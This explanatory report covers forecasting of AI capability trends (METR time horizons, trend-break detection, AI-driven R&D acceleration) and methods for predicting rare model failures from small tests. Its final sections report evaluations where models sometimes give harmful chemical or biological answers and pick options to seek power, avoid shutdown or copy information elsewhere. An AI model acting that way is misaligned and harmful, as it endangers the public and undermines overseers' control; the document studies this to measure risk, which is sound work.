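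The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler confirmed this on METR's data. It included the uncertainty in the human timings when estimating the horizons and the doubling time, which METR's own intervals do not. This made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

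The argument fails if the error grows with task length, because such an error changes the line's slope instead of just shifting the line. METR argued in January 2026 that even this would matter little over the full record, since its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR's times were accurate for the shortest tasks and gradually rose to twice the true length for the longest, the true number of doublings would be 12.3, and the true doubling time would be only 8% longer than measured.

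The same error is far more serious over a short period. Suppose horizons appear to have doubled twice in the last eight months, but the final measurement is twice the true value because METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks. Horizons then doubled only once, and the doubling time is eight months instead of four. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

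Estimates of the growth in time horizons could plausibly be too high or too low. If the longest recorded task times are mostly overestimates, horizons have grown more slowly than they appear to. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the growth would be underestimated. Testing this requires knowing who attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that information.

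Changing the task suite tests some of these concerns. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This suggests that the estimates don't depend much on the testing software, but it is weaker evidence that they don't depend much on the choice of tasks, because the two suites share many tasks.

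### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

The last model METR added to the January suite was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that addresses the shortage of long tasks and the narrow range of work.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, which is close to the pace since GPT-4 in the example above but faster than the long-run pace of six to seven months. Whether this difference is a trend break is a separate statistical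 question. The lengths of the new tasks are largely estimates, so the part of the scale that matters most for forecasts still depends on the least certain human times.

The results were weaker where success is harder to check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at designing evaluations, however. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

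Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, because a program can score attempts at code or mathematics but not the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI likewise says that its own finding of faster progress comes mainly from programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's original tasks all have automatic scoring, so they are the kind of work developers can train for most directly.

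A separate trend for judgement would be valuable, but METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish. Two ratings a year apart show the direction of change but can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the ratings "clearly below" and "borderline above" are.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

A time horizon depends on the kind of task used to measure it. When METR repeated its analysis in other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor visual perception. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons in the other fields also grew roughly exponentially, so a forecaster might apply the growth rate from one field to another, but cannot assume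 that the horizons are the same length.

In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian describe two studies that found this, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found no relation between a model's success and the price of freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. When task length is only weakly related to difficulty, a 50% horizon can still be calculated, but forecasters can't use it to predict which tasks a model will be able to do.

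The software tasks differ from software jobs in that they are self-contained and have clear instructions, and the people timed on them have no previous knowledge of the project. METR says a 2-hour task is best understood as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in 2 hours. Someone familiar with the code would need less time. Models also do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

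Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work using the developers' own records. The OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's report on how its researchers use coding agents, and the Google figures come from documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style horizons. At 80% reliability, these were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

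Naam also gives much larger ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These ratios compare the companies' figures with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. The ratios of 33 and 41 are a better guide to the difference between benchmarks and work, because they compare results for the same models.

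A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If internal horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months at a four-month doubling time, or 35 months at a seven-month doubling time. A factor of 33 is far larger than any difference in the table for Opus 4.6, so no choice of curve could explain it.

Some of the gap may come from how the two horizons are defined. A company's employees know its systems, so they may need 20 minutes for a job that would take METR's contractors an hour, and the same job would then count as a shorter task. Naam responds to the objection that some internal tasks are impossible, which would matter a great deal at 80% reliability. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, a model must solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if a fifth are impossible, it must solve all the others. Naam's benchmark horizons are also uncertain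 because they were converted from another index, not measured by METR.

A 50% horizon would be less sensitive to impossible tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Applying METR's formula to this result and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would put the internal 50% horizon at roughly two hours. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a very short 80% horizon is compatible with useful success on much longer tasks.

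Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. An internal horizon therefore depends on which jobs employees give them. If employees assign harder jobs as the agents improve, measured success may hardly rise.

This weakens Naam's further claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark horizons. The evidence for OpenAI covers only about four months, from June to October 2026. The benchmark trend would predict just one doubling in that time, which a change in the mix of jobs could easily hide. The difference in level between real-world and benchmark horizons is much better supported than the difference in growth rate, whereas in METR's own measurements the growth rate is better supported than the level.

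A time horizon also doesn't directly measure how much work people can hand over. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 reaches 98% only for tasks of about a minute, and even that figure is unreliable because the curve fits poorly at such short lengths. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon, more than its January suite contained in total. Almost none of these tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

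## Can a change in the trend be told from noise?

In METR's long-run record, time horizons have doubled roughly every seven months, but the recent pace looks closer to four. A forecaster has to decide whether the trend has changed or a few recent models happened to score above it. This is an identification problem because several curves can fit a handful of noisy points almost equally well, yet may diverge widely later.

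### How long a break takes to show

Horizons grow by 1/7, or 0.143, doublings a month with a seven-month doubling time, and by 0.25 with a four-month doubling time. A shift from the slower rate to the faster one therefore adds 0.107 doublings a month, which puts the new trend 0.64 doublings above the old one after six months and 1.29 above it after a year.

Suppose individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. A typical model released six months after the break is then 1.3 standard deviations above the old line, and about one model in ten would land that high without any break. After a year the gap is 2.6 standard deviations, and only about one model in 200 would land that high by chance. Testing more models from the first six months helps only a little, because models released soon after the break are still close to the old line. For example, adding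 models from months 2 and 4 raises the evidence from 1.3 standard deviations to 1.6.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the forecaster knows the old trend line exactly and named the date of the break in advance. People usually start looking for a break after noticing some high points, and every date they try is another chance to mistake noise for a break. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they are not independent and the false-alarm rate rises by less than this.

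A one-off jump is also easy to mistake for a new slope. If one model raises the horizon by 0.64 doublings and growth then continues at the old rate, a measurement six months after the break would be the same as under the new slope. Three years after the break, horizons would be 1.6 times as long as the old forecast if there had been a jump, but over 14 times as long under the new slope.

### Rival curves for METR's data

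METR's chart is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which suggests exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This kind of curve rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. METR had tried this shape and placed the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

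Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each group measured error. METR measured it in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same at 4 minutes as at 2 hours. Ge and colleagues squared the error in the horizon itself. A 10% miss on a two-hour horizon (12 minutes) then counts nine times as much as a 100% miss on a four-minute one, so the most recent few models largely determine the curve. Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not fitted its curve to minimise squared error in the horizon itself. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

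They also proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is ability gained mainly from pretraining. "Reasoning" is the gain from training a model to work through a problem in text before answering, and is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so a new component can keep progress going while an older one levels off. The fit put the inflection points at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast is close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens, unless a breakthrough adds another component. Ge and colleagues offer this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

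Later measurements count strongly against the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. If it passes near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, its ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and even the lower limit of the interval was 5.3 hours. The two-component model is harder to test because its predictions matched those of the exponential until July 2026, and by then METR had already warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, so the predicted plateau has not yet appeared.

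The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes for the growth of latent ability. Linear growth in ability makes the time horizon grow exponentially. Quadratic growth makes it grow faster than that, a power law allows either faster or slower growth, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. The table gives the mean forecast dates for two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals. The author links the 125-year horizon to the automation of coding.

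| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The author scored each shape by the logarithm of the probability it gave to results left out of the fit. The total scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between the shapes. A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the early years badly. When the author added those years, the largest difference fell to about 3 points. The longer record also has a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Smooth curves fit a kink poorly, but the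 author did not fit a line with a break there.

A score computed by leaving out one system's result on one task is a weak test of a growth curve, because the other tasks still determine the system's estimated ability and the omission hardly changes it. Results from newer systems have not settled whether the trend has changed. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, and the linear and quadratic forecasts differ by only ten months even at the one-month horizon.

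### Testing for acceleration on later models

A more demanding test hides all the later models and tries to predict them. It needs a measure that covers many years, which is the purpose of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the latent-ability model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025):

score = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is the S-shaped function in METR's formula, θ and b are again ability and difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. The model can compare two systems that share no benchmarks, as long as other systems and benchmarks link them.

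The scale's zero and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were released less than 14 months apart, which implies a pace of about 18 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At that pace, the interval spans nearly five months of progress.

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, in which systems have five attempts to submit working code. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To test each curve, it fitted the curve to early data, measured the error on systems from the following six months, then added the next system to the data and repeated the process. The initial data ended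 in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three, the most accurate forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, perhaps because recent training has not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

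This is better evidence than a close fit to the past, but it relies partly on hindsight. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Knowing about the break improves forecasts of later systems, but the test does not show that anyone could have predicted the break.

### Does acceleration need a scale with equal units?

A more basic objection is that "acceleration" has no definite meaning unless every unit on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Suppose an index goes from 130 to 140 in one year and to 160 in the next, so the rate of progress seems to have doubled. An analyst could relabel 160 as 150 and adjust the curve that links the index to benchmark scores. The new model would make the same predictions about every benchmark, but progress would be steady. Benchmark results can show which system is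 more capable, but the spacing between systems depends partly on the S-shaped curve that the analyst assumed.

This objection considerably weakens claims such as "twice as fast" when they rest on an index. It is less of a problem for claims based on time horizons, because an hour of human work is a unit in its own right. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a measurable quantity has changed, even if the underlying ability has been rising steadily.

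Comparisons between developers can also hold when the scale changes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, nostalgebraist argues that the growth rate of the leading index scores roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's scores began to rise faster. Anthropic's growth rate doubled only in late 2025, and each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its break. Rescaling the higher scores could straighten Anthropic's line, but OpenAI's progress would then appear to slow as its models passed the same scores. If both trends are right, Anthropic's progress sped up relative to OpenAI's on any scale. However, the data for each company are sparse and noisy.

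The combined trend for several companies can bend upward even when none of them starts growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. The leading scores on a capability index can bend in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

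For a forecaster, choosing a scale is much like choosing a functional form. A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so forecasters who extend straight lines on different scales will predict different dates for when a system first completes a particular task, even though the actual date doesn't depend on the scale.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to measure a change in trend at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between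 March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The range shows roughly how much the objection about units matters, since such assumptions affect how far apart the index places its scores.

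Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the comparison period before late 2025, which could also make the later increase look larger than it is. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

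It is also unclear how much of the increase was a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in slope. Scores from newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times when allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start speeding up research. A jump therefore accounts for some of the measured acceleration but not all of it. dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

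Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence the public cannot see. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Outsiders can examine the case for 1.9 on the index, but they must trust METR's judgement that the other evidence supports a similar figure.

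The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at about this rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic said in a public document in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Because the estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below 2.

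### Breaks that appear in one record but not another

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own capability index had risen at a steady rate. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a trend can change at one company and not at another. But it makes it less likely that a cause common to all the leading developers sped up progress at the same time. The two companies' indexes may differ in their tasks and scales, so a straight line on one and a bend on the other are not directly comparable.

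OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a much sharper break. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's measurements for models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the data as the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two connected straight lines, in which loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

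A change this large is hard to dismiss as noise, but it may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, loss should fall quickly only until the company has used up the backlog. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

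A break in the trend for loss does not imply a break in task performance. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a research note of 5 December, observed a break in the trend for OpenAI's loss but not in the Epoch index or METR's own index. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

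Capability can also rise while pretraining loss stays roughly the same. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed that gain.

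### How the cause changes the forecast

When the data don't show whether a trend has jumped once or changed slope, knowing the cause can help. Suppose a developer used to make one unit of progress a year and made two in the past year. The table shows the progress expected over the next two years under four simplified explanations.

| Cause of the faster year | What happens next | Progress in two years |
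|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | The old pace returns at once | 2 units |
| Growth in reinforcement learning that can continue for one more year | One more fast year, then the old pace | 3 units |
| A lasting improvement in research methods | The new pace continues | 4 units |
| AI help with research that doubles the pace every year | The pace rises to 4, then 8 | 12 units |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. That percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

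nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, which is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to AI assistance, because the coding agents of the time were not good enough. This fits the timing of both breaks, but it has to be weighed against internal evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

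Data from OpenAI also raise doubts about the role of AI assistance. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI help had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large effect too, since its models are not far behind. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding tools enormously from July 2026, but the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. This count is an imperfect measure, because better-chosen experiments could speed up progress even if researchers ran no more of them.

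If AI assistance is the main cause of a doubling in the rate of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that capability depends on training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half of past growth and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

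On this account the pace could keep rising, since more capable models would speed up research further, though the computing power available for experiments may limit this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if progress doubled without extra compute, then compute isn't yet a tight limit, but it could become one later. Davidson also points out that doubting AI's role doesn't justify returning to the old forecast, because if progress doubled without much help from AI, ordinary research was more productive than people had thought.

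Some causes of a change in the trend can be tracked directly, which may give earlier warning than waiting a year for capability scores to diverge. dprkay suggests watching the number of researchers, their spending on AI tools and the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning. dprkay suspects that this share is already above half. If so, it cannot double again, and any acceleration that depended on its growth should fade.

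## Can a small test predict rare failures?

A model that misbehaves once in a million queries would probably pass an ordinary safety test, but it would misbehave about a thousand times a day if it received a billion queries daily. Developers usually test for a particular misbehaviour with hundreds or thousands of queries, so they may have to forecast failures they have never seen.

### What zero failures prove

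If a model fails with probability *p* in each of 1,000 independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, so a test with no failures is still compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

If a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The bound is higher when trials are correlated. If 1,000 trials come in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they carry about as much information as 270 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1.1%.

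This calculation assumes only that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but it gives an upper limit on the failure rate rather than a forecast. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that *n* samples almost always show zero failures when the true rate is far below 1/*n*, so a small test can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Over ten billion queries, the first rate gives one failure on average and the second almost certainly gives none.

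### Measuring how close each query comes to a failure

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

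The model that graded those answers may have got some of them wrong. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once. Even so, a pass-or-fail test discards information about how close each request came to producing a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this information. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. The forecast takes five steps:

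1. Estimate *p* for every query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher probability.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents the top 0.1% of queries and the tenth highest represents the top 1%.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share of queries above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten highest scores. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
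5. For a deployment of *n* queries, set the share to 1/*n*, solve for ψ, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the top 1% of queries reach a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴. The value of −log *p* then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend is a straight line, the value falls by another third each time queries become ten times rarer.

| One query in | −log *p* | ψ | Elicitation probability |
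|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.21 | 45% |

No query in this test had more than a tiny chance of causing a failure, but the worst query in 100,000 is forecast to cause one about 1.7% of the time.

### Why the highest scores might form a line

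Extreme value theory describes the largest value in a large random sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three types as the sample grows. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above *x* is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. When *x* is large, this is almost equal to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in *x* with slope −1/β.

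The theory doesn't establish whether the scores belong to the Gumbel type or how large a test must be before the line appears. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with scaling laws. Picking the worst of *n* random queries is a crude form of optimisation, and −log *p* is the model's loss on the unwanted output. In pretraining, the logarithm of the loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rises, so it might do the same as the logarithm of *n* rises. This analogy makes a line plausible, but the case for using one depends mainly on how well the forecasts work.

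### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save compute, they defined the behaviour as producing one fixed sentence, because its probability can be calculated in a single pass through the model.

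They compared the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal fit, which uses a bell curve for all the scores. They measured error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual probabilities, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 for the line and 2.4 for the log-normal fit, or factors of about 50 and 250. Underestimates, which give developers false reassurance, made up 34% of the line's forecasts and 72% of the log-normal fit's.

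The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses may have mattered little in practice, because the probabilities of a fixed sentence were tiny. The average error was under 2 percentage points in every setting.

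Larger tests helped the line much more than the log-normal fit. The table averages the errors over all deployment sizes.

| Queries in the test | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the line | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Error of the log-normal fit | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, and adding more of them reveals little about the worst ones.

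Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a chosen threshold, and the chance that a whole deployment would produce at least one bad output. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Error of the line | Error of the log-normal fit |
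|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse | Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse | Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | Share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The log-normal fit does especially badly on shares because a small error in ψ produces a large error in rarity. In the worked example, a score difference of 0.41 corresponds to a tenfold difference in how common the queries are.

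Jones and colleagues tested for misaligned choices with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying important information elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the misaligned option. The error of 0.06 is small partly because many of these probabilities were already high. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

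In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts' average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not rise. When that probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in the deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. These deployments had at most 10,000 queries, so the extrapolation was shorter than in the main experiment.

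The longest forecast of the highest probability went from 100 queries to 90,000, a 900-fold increase. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but testing whether it does would require measuring an enormous number of queries.

### Chance in the test and in the deployment

The line depends on only ten queries, and chance affects which queries rank highest. A test of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no query from the true top 0.1%, and a 10% chance of containing at least one from the top 0.01%. In the worked example, if the probability measured for the top 0.1% is about three times too high, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 rises from 1.7% to 6.4%. If it is about three times too low, the forecast falls to 0.3%.

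Jones and colleagues found that, for misuse, averaging forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error in the share of dangerous queries from 0.80 to 0.38. This suggests that about half of the error came from the choice of test queries. A developer with only one test set can't average out that part of the error.

The worst query in a deployment is also random. Even if the line in the worked example were exactly right, the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries would fall between about 0.6% and 12% in 95% of deployments. No test can remove this uncertainty, because it comes from queries that users have not yet sent.

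Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated how much each source of error contributes to the forecast when the tail is perfectly straight. For a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the mean squared error was 10.4, with scores measured in units of the rise as queries become *e* (about 2.7) times rarer. Randomness in the worst deployment query contributed 1.6 and bias in the method 1.0. The other 7.8, or three quarters, came from chance in the ten highest test scores. A typical error is therefore about 3.2 units (the square root of 10.4), as large as the effect of getting the number of deployment queries wrong by a factor of 25.

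This noise depends on the ratio of deployment size to test size. For a given ratio, the test size hardly matters, so a larger test reduces the noise only by shortening the extrapolation. Fitting the line to more than ten scores often reduces the noise too, but it includes less extreme queries, which may not lie on the same line.

The bias arises because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as exactly the one-in-1,000 level, when on average it is rarer than that. This makes the fitted line rise too fast. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the worst case expected in a deployment with 4.6 times as many queries. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that overestimates were more common than underestimates and grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias for a straight tail.

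### When the tail changes shape

The line can also fail because the test does not sample far enough into the tail. If scores rise more slowly than the line among rarer queries, the forecast is too high, and if they rise faster, it is too low. In either case, the ten points may appear to fall on a straight line because they cover only a tenfold range of rarity.

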